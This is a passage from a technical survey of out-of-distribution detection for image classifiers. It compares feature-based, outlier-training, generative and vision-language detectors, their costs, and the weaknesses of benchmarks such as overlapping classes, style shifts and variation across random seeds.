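Each entry of the matrix is the product of two features' responses at the same position, summed over the image. If both features respond with strengths (1, 0, 1, 0) at four positions, their entry is 2. If the second instead responds with (0, 1, 0, 1), the entry is 0. Rearranging the positions in the same way for both features does not change the entry, so the matrix records which features occur together but not where. To emphasise strong responses, the detector also raises the responses to powers of up to 10 before multiplying them, then takes the corresponding root of the sum.

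For each class, the detector records the smallest and largest value of every entry among the training images assigned to that class. If an entry for a new image falls outside the range for the image's predicted class, the detector measures how far outside it is as a fraction of the nearest limit. With a range of 2 to 5, a value of 4 counts as 0, 6 as 0.2 and 1 as 0.5. The detector adds up these deviations within each layer, divides each sum by that layer's average for held-out familiar images, and then adds the results across layers. A large total marks the image as unfamiliar.

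On a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, Sastry and Oore's detector missed 2.4% of house numbers when it accepted 95% of familiar images, compared with 12.2% for a Mahalanobis detector, 29.7% for ODIN and 49.5% for softmax. ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector had an advantage in this comparison, because they were tuned on samples of the unfamiliar images, which Sastry and Oore's detector doesn't need. But on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, their detector did worse than the Mahalanobis detector, missing 19.2% of the house numbers compared with 8.1%. They also report that it performs poorly on near-OOD images, such as CIFAR-100 photographs shown to a CIFAR-10 network.

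Early layers separated familiar from unfamiliar images better than late ones in all their tests. These layers respond to edges and local patterns, so they should be sensitive to a new scanner or to fog even when the object is known. They may also pick up differences in how two data sets were resized or compressed, which would make detection look easier than it is. They are unlikely to flag the leopard-print sofa, because its texture statistics could fall within the range for real leopards.

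Recent results differ on how useful individual layers are for detection. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) measured detection at each layer of a ResNet-18. Early layers were good candidates for detecting covariate shift, but the best layer varied with the kind of unfamiliar image. Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), in *Mysteries of the Deep*, found that a single earlier layer rarely beats the last one.

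The disagreement probably comes partly from how the detectors use the layers. Meza De la Jara and colleagues apply the network's final classification step to features from earlier layers, although that step wasn't trained on them. Sastry and Oore compare each layer's features with those the same layer produced on the training data. Their method could therefore pick up useful information in an early layer that the first method misses.

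Averaging confidence over several layers worked better, though mainly for CLIP. The researchers choose the combination of layers whose scores for familiar images are most concentrated, as measured by entropy, and always include the last layer. For one version of CLIP, which recognised the ImageNet classes from their names without training on their labels, this lowered the average FPR95 from 42.3% to 30.7%. FPR95 fell from 57.3% to 25.5% on textures but rose from 37.4% to 45.6% on one set of scenes. Vision transformers trained on class labels hardly improved. A weakness of the selection rule is that it would favour a score that was the same for every image, which could not separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

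### When training discards the change

A detector that uses a classifier's features fails if training has removed the difference it needs. *Beyond the Class Subspace* argues that this is likely when all training images come from one domain, such as microscope slides of one kind of tissue or images from one satellite. Every class shares the same colours, sensor and style, so this information does not help to tell the classes apart. The training loss therefore does not reward the network for keeping it, and weight decay encourages the network to discard it.

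The argument is exact for a linear model. Let an image be $x = y\,a + s$, where the label $y$ is 1 or −1, $a$ is the direction that separates the classes and $s$ is unrelated to the label. The features are $Ax$, and training penalises large entries in $A$. Any part of $A$ that responds to directions perpendicular to $a$ adds to the penalty without improving classification, so the best solution sets it to zero. If an unfamiliar image differs from a familiar one only by a change $\delta$ perpendicular to $a$, the two have the same features, because $A\delta = 0$.

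Deep networks are less extreme, but the paper reports a similar pattern, which it calls domain-sensitivity collapse. It measures how many directions the features really use with the effective rank, computed from the share $\hat\lambda_i$ of the total variance that falls in each direction:

$$r_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \hat\lambda_i \log \hat\lambda_i\Big)$$

If four directions each have 25% of the variance, the effective rank is 4. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, it is about 1.2. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, but after training on six classes of colon tissue, their effective rank was only 5.2. The effective rank was close to the number of classes in six of eight data sets. The exceptions were photographs of rocks and of waste, whose classes are more varied.

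The paper derives an upper limit on how much the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images can differ. For a nearest-neighbour detector, the limit is small if the two groups are similar in the directions that separate classes and vary little in other directions. The stated limit is somewhat too tight because the proof mixes ordinary and squared distances, but the reasoning holds. A Mahalanobis detector amplifies directions with little variation, which is why the point (0, 2) stood out in the earlier example. If the network sets the second feature to zero for every image, that point becomes (0, 0) and the detector has no difference in that feature to amplify.

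In practice the loss is only partial. In nearly all the tests, unfamiliar images still varied more outside the class directions than familiar ones. Mahalanobis and ViM can use this remaining variation, which helps explain why they did much better than softmax on images from other domains.

To preserve more of this information, the researchers use Teacher-Guided Training. The teacher is DINOv2, which learned from images of many domains and stays unchanged throughout. For each training image, they take the teacher's features and remove the directions that separate the class averages. A small additional network must predict the remainder from the classifier's own features. Training minimises

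$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\big(1 - \cos(\text{prediction}, \text{remainder})\big)$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the ordinary classification loss and $\lambda$ is set to 1. The classifier can succeed only if its features keep some information about style and sensor. After training, the team discards the teacher and the additional network, so the finished classifier runs at its normal speed.

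The paper treats unfamiliar images as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of familiar images flagged when the threshold catches 95% of unfamiliar ones. This definition also applies to its results for colon tissue and clothing. The table gives this false-alarm rate for ResNet-50, averaged over the eight data sets.

| Detector | Other domains, ordinary training | Other domains, with teacher | Left-out classes, ordinary training | Left-out classes, with teacher |
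|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 51.3% | 42.2% | 73.0% | 66.7% |
| Energy | 52.7% | 41.7% | 73.9% | 67.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 35.0% | 22.7% | 70.3% | 68.4% |
| ViM | 26.4% | 15.7% | 70.1% | 60.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 25.6% | 13.9% | 70.1% | 59.1% |
| Mahalanobis on DINOv2 alone | 1.1% | – | 81.2% | – |

The method improves every detector on average and mostly preserves accuracy, although accuracy on yoga poses fell by 4.1 points. Left-out classes from the same domain remain a serious problem. To catch 95% of the images from these classes, even the best detector in the table would flag more than half of all familiar images.

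The strongest evidence for the theory may come from DINOv2 itself. With its original features, a Mahalanobis detector had a false-alarm rate of 1.1% on images from other domains. Ordinary training on the class labels of a single domain raised that rate to 22.3% but lowered the rate for left-out classes from 81.2% to 68.3%. The network became better at telling similar classes apart but less sensitive to a change of domain. Teacher-guided training lowered the 22.3% only to 21.5% here, perhaps because the teacher and student started out identical.

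The results for ResNet-50 support the claim that better training can preserve more of the information a detector needs. They don't support the broader conclusion, drawn by some researchers, that a classifier's features can never be sufficient for detection.

### What each detector costs

For a car or a hospital scanner, the choice of detector also depends on how much time and memory it needs. The examples in this table assume a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, about 1.28 million training images, and four bytes per number.

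| Detector | Extra work per image | Data to store besides the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, maximum logit, energy | Almost none | None |
| ODIN | A gradient for every pixel and a second pass through the network | Temperature and step size |
| ReAct | One comparison per feature | One ceiling |
| ASH, SCALE | Finding the strongest features | One percentage |
| Mahalanobis | A distance to each class mean | Class means and one covariance matrix, about 25 MB |
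| Relative Mahalanobis | One further distance | One further mean and covariance matrix, about 17 MB more |
| ViM | One projection | The main directions and a scaling constant, at most about 17 MB |
| Nearest neighbours | A search through the stored features | Features of all training images, about 10 GB |
| Gram matrices | Feature products in every layer | Two limits per class, layer, power and entry |

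The nearest-neighbour detector needs less space if it stores only a sample of the training images. The Gram detector can need even more space than the nearest-neighbour detector. A single layer with 256 features has 32,896 different entries, so ten powers, two limits and 1,000 classes require about 658 million numbers, or 2.6 GB. Sastry and Oore therefore store limits for the sum of each row instead of for each entry. This reduces the storage for the layer to about 20 MB and changed their results by less than half a percentage point.

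Retraining the classifier changes its features and logits, so the team must recompute any stored means, ranges or neighbours and set the threshold again, even if the new classifier is more accurate and has the same classes.

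## Detectors with their own training or a second model

Post-hoc detectors can use only what a classifier has already learned. A team that can retrain the classifier may instead include examples of unfamiliar images in the training data. Another option, given enough computing power, is to add a second model, which may retain information that the classifier discarded.

### Training with example outliers

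In Outlier Exposure, the classifier trains on two collections of images at once. It learns the familiar images $x$ with their labels $y$ as usual. For images $x'$ from an unrelated collection, the outliers, it learns to give all $k$ classes the same probability. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, add a second term to the ordinary loss for this purpose:

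$$L = -\log p_y(x) + \lambda\Big(-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{c=1}^{k}\log p_c(x')\Big)$$

*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* sets $\lambda$, the weight on the outlier term of the loss, to 0.5 for images. With three classes, that term before weighting is 1.10 if the model gives an outlier equal probabilities and 3.08 if it gives 98%, 1% and 1%, so training lowers confidence on outliers. After training, the detector score is the ordinary softmax confidence.

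For small images, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection gathered from the web. For larger images, they came from a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes. The researchers removed images that also appeared in the familiar data and tested on other collections. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Familiar images | Softmax, ordinary training | Softmax, Outlier Exposure |
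|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365, photographs of scenes | 66.5% | 90.6% |

A classifier trained on example outliers may learn to recognise only those outliers. When Hendrycks and colleagues used noisy copies of images as outliers, the network memorised the noise pattern and detected other unfamiliar images no better than before. Real photographs worked much better, provided they were varied. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the area under the precision-recall curve was 78.5% with ten classes of outliers and 85.1% with 30, but only 85.3% with 50. The number of images mattered less, and 50,000 worked nearly as well as a much larger sample.

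The outliers do not have to resemble the images the detector will receive. The house-number classifier trained with natural photographs as outliers, yet it became better at detecting emojis and letters. Outliers that differ from the familiar data in some trivial way are more of a problem, because the network can reduce the extra loss term by learning only that difference. The researchers saw this in experiments with text, where detection improved after they formatted the outliers more like the familiar data. A difference in resolution or compression could have the same effect in images.

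### Making outliers from the training images

Researchers have also tried generating outliers for teams that have no suitable collection. In an early comparison on CIFAR-10 by Hendrycks and colleagues, generated outliers raised the AUROC from 88.1% to 89.6%, while real ones raised it to 97.2%. Newer methods generate outliers with diffusion models. *GOOD* (2025) uses a classifier to steer such a model towards images that are unlikely under the training data. Its outliers can only be as varied as what the diffusion model has learned, a limit acknowledged in the paper.

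ASCOOD, a method presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, needs neither a generator nor outside images. Regmi, in *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*, starts from a training image $x$ and tries to destroy the object while leaving the background alone. The method computes how strongly each pixel affects the logit $z_y$ of the correct class, keeps the largest of these values, sets the rest to zero and adds a large multiple of the result to the image:

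$$G = \frac{\partial z_y}{\partial x}, \qquad x' = x + \alpha\, G_{\text{largest}}$$

Given a photograph of a duck on a lake, one method distorts the pixels showing the duck and keeps the lake. It then trains the network to assign equal probability to every class for this image, as in Outlier Exposure, so the network learns not to identify a waterbird from the lake alone.

Adding the gradient, rather than subtracting it, raises the logit of the correct class even as the object disappears. It therefore produces an outlier that the network would otherwise accept with confidence. In a test on car models left out of training, the AUROC was 91.9% with adding, 86.3% with subtracting and 85.4% with shuffling the important pixels.

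ASCOOD also standardises the features. For each image, it subtracts the mean of the $m$ features, divides by their standard deviation and multiplies by a constant $\sigma$. Every feature vector then has length $\sigma\sqrt{m-1}$, which is about 11.3 for the 512 features of a ResNet-18 with $\sigma = 0.5$. The network can no longer become more confident by producing longer feature vectors, although larger weights in the last layer could still increase its confidence.

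Regmi tested the method on the bird and hair-colour tasks that Ming and colleagues used to study misleading cues. According to the appendix of the preprint, *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (2024), the background matched the type of bird in about 90% of the training images, and grey hair and male gender went together about 80% of the time. The table gives the AUROC for both tasks.

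| Method | Scenes without birds | Bald men |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, ordinary training | 77.2% | 82.5% |
| ViM, ordinary training | 85.3% | 82.7% |
| SCALE, ordinary training | 91.9% | 72.6% |
| Outlier Exposure with photographs of cars | 92.6% | 70.2% |
| ASCOOD | 97.5% | 86.5% |

ASCOOD had the highest AUROC on both tasks and lowered classification accuracy by less than 0.2 points. Outlier Exposure helped on the bird task but did worse than ordinary training on the face task. A bald man differs from the familiar faces only in his hair, and training on photographs of cars does not teach the network to use hair as a feature.

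Regmi tuned the settings on separate sets of unfamiliar images and chose different detector scores for different benchmarks, which favours ASCOOD. But the choice of score probably does not explain its lead on the bird task. ASCOOD used ODIN there, and a variant of ODIN reached only 77.2% with an ordinary network.

A more serious limitation is that ASCOOD relies on the network to locate the object. If a network recognised waterbirds only by the lake behind them, the largest gradients would lie on the water, and the method would destroy the water and leave the bird intact. The networks in these two tests were pretrained on ImageNet, so they had probably learned to recognise birds and faces to some extent. A network trained from scratch with the same misleading backgrounds would be a harder test.

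On 100 ImageNet classes, ASCOOD had an average AUROC of 94.0% over three sets of unfamiliar images, compared with 90.4% for Dream-OOD, which generates its outliers with a diffusion model. On a set chosen to resemble ImageNet closely, ASCOOD scored 83.9% and Dream-OOD 83.3%.

Cheng, Jiang and Li (2025), in *A Unified Interpretation of Training-Time Out-of-Distribution Detection*, offer a single explanation for why training methods of this kind work. They report that networks trained this way rely on more complex interactions between parts of the input. They argue that near-OOD images are hard to detect because their interactions resemble those of familiar images, and that these training methods reduce the resemblance.

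### The failure of likelihood

A generative model learns what its training images look like, without necessarily learning classes. Several kinds assign each image a likelihood, a measure of how probable the image is under the model. A low likelihood would seem to indicate an unfamiliar image.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that a generative model can assign higher likelihood to out-of-distribution images than to images like those it was trained on. They trained the generative model Glow on CIFAR-10 and measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where lower means more likely. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits, while photographs of house numbers from the SVHN data set averaged 2.389. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the total difference is about 3,300 bits. The model therefore assigned a typical house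 number a likelihood about $2^{3300}$ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 image.

The same reversal occurred with two other kinds of generative model and with other pairs of data sets. It did not occur in both directions, since a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood.

Part of the reason is that images of house numbers are less varied than the familiar images. Suppose a model describes one pixel value with a Gaussian distribution centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 10. A familiar value of 10 has 61% of the density at the centre. If unfamiliar values all lie close to 0, each is more likely than a typical familiar value, and these small differences multiply over thousands of pixels. Nalisnick and colleagues derive a similar explanation for a simplified version of Glow.

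Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, looked at what such models learn. Glow is a normalising flow, a model that converts an image into random-looking noise through a series of reversible steps. In a typical step, the flow leaves half of the pixels unchanged, often in a checkerboard pattern, and uses them to transform the other half:

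$$y = \big(x_{\text{hidden}} + t(x_{\text{visible}})\big)\, e^{\,s(x_{\text{visible}})}$$

A small network computes $s$ and $t$. Large values of $s$ raise the likelihood directly, but large values of $y$ lower it, because the flow's final output should look like standard Gaussian noise. A large $s$ therefore increases the likelihood overall only if $-t$ is a good prediction of the hidden pixel. For a single pixel with prediction error $e$, the relevant terms of the log-likelihood are $s - \tfrac{1}{2}e^2\exp(2s)$. Their maximum over $s$ is $-\log e - \tfrac{1}{2}$, so halving the error adds one bit to the log-likelihood.

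A model can predict a pixel from its neighbours without recognising what the image shows, because neighbouring pixels have similar colours in nearly all photographs. Prediction is easiest in images with large areas of one colour, such as many pictures of house numbers. "Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data" shows that a flow trained on pictures of clothing predicts the hidden pixels of handwritten digits just as well. It concludes that flows learn local correlations between pixels more than the content of the image.

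Their experiments support this. Flows detected unfamiliar data better when the researchers restricted the small network so that it could not copy local detail. The improvement was larger when they trained flows on the features of an ImageNet classifier instead of on pixels. These flows had an AUROC close to 100% when the familiar data were faces or house numbers. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data, the AUROC was only 73%, but the ranking was no longer reversed.

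Training with example outliers can also correct the ranking. Hendrycks and colleagues tested PixelCNN++, which predicts an image pixel by pixel, on CIFAR-10 and house numbers. Outlier Exposure raised its AUROC from 15.8% to 75.8%.

### What diffusion models measure

A diffusion model is trained to remove noise from images. A detector can add noise to a test image, use the model to remove it, and measure how much the result differs from the original. A model trained only on in-distribution images should restore such images more accurately than others.

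This reconstruction error can fail in much the same way as likelihood, because some images are simply easier to clean up. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, prove this for an ideal model by splitting the difference in average error between unfamiliar and familiar images into two parts:

$$\text{difference} = \underbrace{(U_{\text{unfamiliar}} - U_{\text{familiar}})}_{\text{can be negative}} + \underbrace{M}_{\text{never negative}}$$

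Here $U$ is the error that remains even with the best possible model for that kind of image, and $M$ is the extra error from using a model trained on a different kind. Suppose familiar images have an unavoidable error of 5, while unfamiliar ones have an unavoidable error of 2 and the mismatch adds 1.5. The unfamiliar images then have a total error of 3.5, which is below 5, so the detector would rate them as more familiar than the familiar images.

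Newer methods therefore also measure how the model responds to the image. Javid and colleagues change the noisy image slightly in random directions, measure how much the model's internal features change, and combine this sensitivity with the reconstruction error. In *EigenScore*, Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimate the model's uncertainty about the clean image, which should be greater for unfamiliar images. They note that earlier diffusion detectors often fail when CIFAR-10 is the familiar dataset and CIFAR-100 the unfamiliar one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) describes another group of methods that skip reconstruction and use the process of adding noise instead.

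### Comparing an image with words

CLIP and similar vision-language models convert images and text into lists of numbers that can be compared directly. A detector can therefore check an image against the names of the known classes without training on any labelled examples. Let $a_c$ be a positive number that grows with the similarity between the image and the name of class $c$. A method called MCM turns these matches into softmax probabilities and uses the largest as its score:

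$$S_{\text{MCM}} = \frac{\max_{c} a_c}{\sum_{c\,\in\,\text{known}} a_c}$$

Like softmax confidence in an ordinary classifier, this score depends only on how the known classes compare with each other. Methods with negative labels add a long list of other words, chosen because they do not describe any known class:

$$S_{\text{negative}} = \frac{\sum_{c\,\in\,\text{known}} a_c}{\sum_{c\,\in\,\text{known}} a_c + \sum_{c\,\in\,\text{negative}} a_c}$$

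Suppose the known classes are panda and tiger, and a picture of bamboo has a match of 8 for "panda", because pandas often appear with bamboo, and 1 for "tiger". The MCM score is 8/9, or 89%. If "bamboo" is a negative label with a match of 27, the score drops to 9/36, or 25%.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that out-of-distribution images close to the known classes still tend to match the known class names best. Their method, SynOOD, generates such images for training. A language model that accepts images lists what else is in a photograph, such as the bamboo and railing around a panda. A diffusion model then gradually replaces the panda with these things, guided by the energy score of a ResNet-50. The researchers use the generated images to adjust the features of some negative labels and a small layer after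 CLIP's image encoder. With ImageNet as the in-distribution data, they report an AUROC 2.80 points higher and an FPR95 11.13 points lower than existing methods.

### Distances in the features of a broadly trained model

A second model can also detect unfamiliar images without using text. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared six broadly trained vision transformers of the same size, without adapting them to ImageNet. The unfamiliar images were photographs of plants and animals, two sets of scenes, and textures. DINOv2 with a nearest-neighbour detector had an average FPR95 of 29.27%, compared with 54.23% for a CLIP-type model, even though the researchers chose the best of four detector scores for models of that type.

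Zhao and colleagues suggest that DINOv2 does better because its training rewards attention to fine detail, while a caption describes an image only as a whole. They also report an FPR95 of 8.9% for DINOv2 on two harder test sets. This is probably a misprint, because it would mean the images most like the known classes were the easiest to detect.

Training DINOv2 further on the ImageNet classes made detection worse on three of the four main test sets. *Beyond the Class Subspace* similarly found that training DINOv2 on the labels of a single domain made it less sensitive to images from other domains. A team that uses DINOv2 as a second model may therefore do best to leave it unchanged.

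### Were the unfamiliar classes really unfamiliar?

The main objection to these results is that a broadly trained model may have been trained on the supposedly unfamiliar classes. Benchmarks use pictures of plants, rooms and everyday objects, which are common on the web. A list of negative labels may even contain the names of the test classes. The detector would then be recognising familiar classes, and its benchmark score would be weak evidence of how it handles new ones. Outlier Exposure has a milder form of this problem, because removing duplicate images from the outliers does not remove other pictures of the same classes.

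A deployed monitor may draw on any available knowledge, because its task is to flag images that the classifier cannot handle. If a wildlife classifier has no class for foxes, it does not matter whether the monitor flags a fox because its training data contained none or because it was trained to recognize them.

This reply is convincing for inputs covered by the second model's training data but not by the classifier's. It does not justify using the same scores to predict performance on things absent from both, such as a new type of vehicle or a fault in a new sensor. A fairer test for those would use images of things that did not exist when the second model was trained.

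Detectors that rely on web pre-training are probably weaker on rare medical images and images from unusual sensors, which are scarce on the web and may differ in ways that have no everyday name. The evidence is limited. The DINOv2 detector that failed on left-out classes of colon tissue fits this explanation, but it also did poorly on left-out clothing items, which are common on the web. Close resemblance between classes may therefore matter as much as a lack of similar images in pre-training.

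### Cost and running time

Methods that retrain the classifier add most of their computation before use, while a second model adds computation for every image. The DINOv2 figure in the table assumes 768 features, about 1.28 million training images and four bytes per number.

| Approach | Work before use | Extra work per image |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | Collecting outliers and ten further rounds of training | Almost none |
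| ASCOOD | An extra gradient and an outlier for each training image | Almost none, or a gradient and a second pass with ODIN |
| Normalising flow | Training a second model | One pass through that model |
| Diffusion model | Training a second model | Several passes, often many |
| CLIP with class names | Choosing the words and computing their features once | One pass through the image encoder |
| DINOv2 with nearest neighbours | Storing the features of all training images, about 4 GB | One pass and a search |

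Diffusion detectors are the hardest to fit into a system that must respond quickly. Javid and colleagues' method of measuring sensitivity takes two evaluations for each direction, so ten directions at three noise levels would require 60 evaluations. They still report that their detector runs more than 30 times faster than EigenScore. Barkley and Culbertson (2025) report in *SCOPED* that their detector needs a tenth as many passes through the model as earlier diffusion methods. Li and colleagues report that SynOOD takes under 2 milliseconds per image. The two diffusion papers compare their speed with other diffusion detectors, and all these times depend on the hardware, so the results do not show how a diffusion detector's speed would compare with CLIP's on a car's own computer.

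Outlier Exposure and ASCOOD also change the classifier, so the team has to check its accuracy again. A separate model leaves the classifier unchanged and keeps working when the team replaces the classifier, as long as the familiar data stay the same. But it has no information about which images the classifier can handle, so it may flag some that the classifier labels correctly and accept others that the classifier gets wrong.

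## What benchmark scores show about detection

Researchers compare detectors on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of familiar and unfamiliar images with agreed measures of success. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers usually build a benchmark from two data sets whose class labels do not overlap. They train the classifier on part of the first set and use the rest as familiar test images. The unfamiliar test images come from the second set.

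OpenOOD, released in 2022, standardised this procedure. It uses handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet as the familiar data, and pairs each with a near-OOD and a far-OOD group of test sets. Similar benchmarks exist for medical images, such as OpenMIBOOD, and for road scenes. *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, by Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski, lists the winners of OpenOOD's eight comparisons. Five detectors came first at least once, beating the runner-up by 0.1 to 2.5 points of AUROC. Whether such leads show that one detector is better depends on what the unfamiliar sets contain and how much the scores vary between training runs.

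### Known classes among the unfamiliar images

Two images can have different labels and still show the same thing. Long and colleagues give the example of "African bush elephant", which counts as unfamiliar even though ImageNet has an "African elephant" class. A picture labelled "athlete" may show a T-shirt, which is another known class. Yang and colleagues, who made ImageNet-OOD, found "pastry dough" in an older test set, although "dough" is an ImageNet class.

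Suppose 10% of the supposedly unfamiliar images show known classes, and a detector perfectly separates the rest from the familiar images. It should rank the mislabelled images no differently from the familiar ones, so its AUROC is 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50%, or 95%. Its FPR95 is 9.5%, because it correctly accepts 95% of the mislabelled images. A worse detector could score higher by reacting to something irrelevant, such as a difference in camera between the two sets of images.

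The images in NINCO, a 2023 test set for ImageNet classifiers, were inspected by hand to remove any that contained objects from ImageNet classes. Long and colleagues object that such work is laborious and subjective. They also doubt that a sharp line separates in-distribution from out-of-distribution images, and compare drawing one to deciding how many grains of sand one can take from a heap before it stops being a heap.

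Wang and colleagues found that Outlier Exposure, which trains detectors on example outliers, scored almost perfectly on standard small benchmarks but struggled on larger ones. They attribute much of its earlier success to training outliers that resembled the test images.

### New classes or a new style?

Unfamiliar images often differ from familiar ones in style as well as content. A detector that flags photographs from another collection may be reacting to the new classes, the framing, or the way the files were processed. Rotating, resizing or compressing an image can shift the detector's score without changing the image's content.

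To reduce such differences, Yang and colleagues drew the 31,807 images of ImageNet-OOD from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that also contains ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They removed every category broader or narrower than a known class. They also removed all living things, because the collection's hierarchy mixes biological and everyday categories and, for example, does not place "cattle" under "herbivore". ImageNet-OOD therefore cannot show how well a detector flags an unknown animal.

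The table gives the average AUROC for seven of the nine detectors tested on 13 convolutional networks. OpenImage-O is a hand-selected set of new classes from a different photo collection. In the last column, the familiar images are renditions of known ImageNet classes, such as cartoons, and the unfamiliar ones come from ImageNet-OOD.

| Detector | ImageNet against OpenImage-O | ImageNet against ImageNet-OOD | Renditions against ImageNet-OOD |
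|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 84.6% | 79.8% | 48.0% |
| Maximum logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 40.4% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 38.9% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 35.9% |
| ASH | 90.1% | 79.5% | 46.2% |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.0% | 59.3% | 36.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0% | 64.8% | 37.8% |

On OpenImage-O, ASH beat softmax by 5.5 points. On ImageNet-OOD, it fell slightly behind, and no detector beat softmax by a full point. The two sets also contain different classes, so style may not explain the whole change. The last column gives more direct evidence of the effect of style. Every value is below 50%, so the detectors usually rated a known object in an unusual style as less familiar than an ordinary photograph of an unknown object. Softmax made this mistake least often.

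Even a small change to an image can affect its detection scores. Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly, and the network still recognised it with 98% confidence. Before the zoom, the energy, ViM and ReAct scores each ranked the photograph above 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images. Afterwards, energy ranked it above 83.7%, and the other two above about 61%.

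Detectors applied to five ResNet-50s with random weights should have an AUROC close to 50% on any test set, because an untrained network has no familiar data. The AUROC was close to 50% on ImageNet-OOD, but the detectors tended to flag blurred images and accept noisy ones, so they responded to image quality even though the networks had learned no classes.

Long and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion after splitting images from ImageNet-21K into 64 groups, with eight levels of difference in content and eight in style. To measure the two separately, they used CLIP's text features for class names combined with style descriptions, and learned a rotation that puts content in one half of the feature vector and style in the other. With softmax confidence, the AUROC rose by 5.6 points per level of content difference and fell by about 2 points per level of style difference. With nearest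 neighbours, it rose by 6.6 points and fell by 2.2.

The two findings are compatible because Long and colleagues varied the style of the test images within one collection, where styles are fairly alike. When they generated images in more drastic styles, such as paper cut-outs, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC rose by 2.9 points per level of style and 2.7 per level of content. Content therefore matters most when styles are similar, but a strong change of style can matter as much as content.

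### Gains from misclassified familiar images

A detector can improve its benchmark score without getting better at recognising unfamiliar images. Suppose a classifier gets two familiar images right and one wrong. A detector scores each image for familiarity, giving the correctly classified ones 9 and 7, the misclassified one 4, and an unfamiliar image 6. Two of the three familiar images score above the unfamiliar one, so the AUROC is 67%. A newer detector that gives the misclassified image 8 and leaves the other scores unchanged has an AUROC of 100%.

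If the aim is to catch failures, a detector should flag both the misclassified image and the unfamiliar one, and the newer detector is worse at this. Under the old scores, both correct images rank above both failures, so the AUROC is 100%. Under the new scores, the correct image with a score of 7 ranks below the misclassified image, so the AUROC drops to 75%.

Yang and colleagues found this pattern when they compared the maximum logit with softmax. The two ranked the ImageNet-OOD images almost identically, but the maximum logit ranked more of the misclassified familiar images highly. It therefore scored 0.7 points higher at detecting new classes but 2.8 points lower at detecting failures (84.1% against 86.9%). Softmax was the best of the nine detectors in all five of their failure-detection tests. They conclude that newer detectors gained mainly by accepting misclassified familiar images.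 But their detailed evidence concerns the maximum logit, and the study predates detectors such as Mahalanobis++.

### Random seeds and data splits

A number called the seed determines the random weights a network has when training begins. Szyc and colleagues trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 ten times with different seeds and used house numbers as the unfamiliar images. Accuracy hardly changed, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 points. The AUROC of a nearest-neighbour detector varied by 50 points between the best and worst runs, and its rank among seven detectors ranged from first to last. The AUROC of the softmax detector varied by only 3.3 points.

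The choice of model and training images also had large effects on AUROC. The maximum logit scored 89.0%, 80.1% and 70.1% on house numbers with three public versions of ResNet for CIFAR-10, all with accuracy between 92.9% and 94.5%. Every detector's AUROC on house numbers varied by more than 10 points across ten runs with different splits of CIFAR-100 into training and test images. Drawing a different sample of unfamiliar images from the same set changed the AUROC by only about one point.

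Szyc and colleagues suggest that a feature-based detector needs a good description of each class's distribution, while a classifier needs only a boundary between classes. CIFAR-10 has about 5,000 training images per class, which is few for features with about 2,000 dimensions. Two networks can therefore learn similar boundaries but arrange the images differently around them.

The 50-point range is probably an extreme case. With CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, the nearest-neighbour detector averaged 64% on the ten networks with different seeds but scored 86% to 89% on the three public versions, so the networks in the seed experiment may have suited it unusually badly. Some rankings were also stable across seeds. In tests between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, energy, the maximum logit and softmax were always the top three. A lead of a fraction of a point from one training run is still weak evidence,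 and Szyc and colleagues recommend repeated runs with confidence intervals.

### Misleading backgrounds

Standard benchmarks can also make detection look easier than it is if their unfamiliar images lack the cues that mislead a classifier. Ming and colleagues showed that detectors trained on images of birds often accept empty lakes and forests as familiar when the birds usually appeared against such backgrounds. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2025) extended these tests to five tasks and proposed a detector, SPROD, to address the problem.

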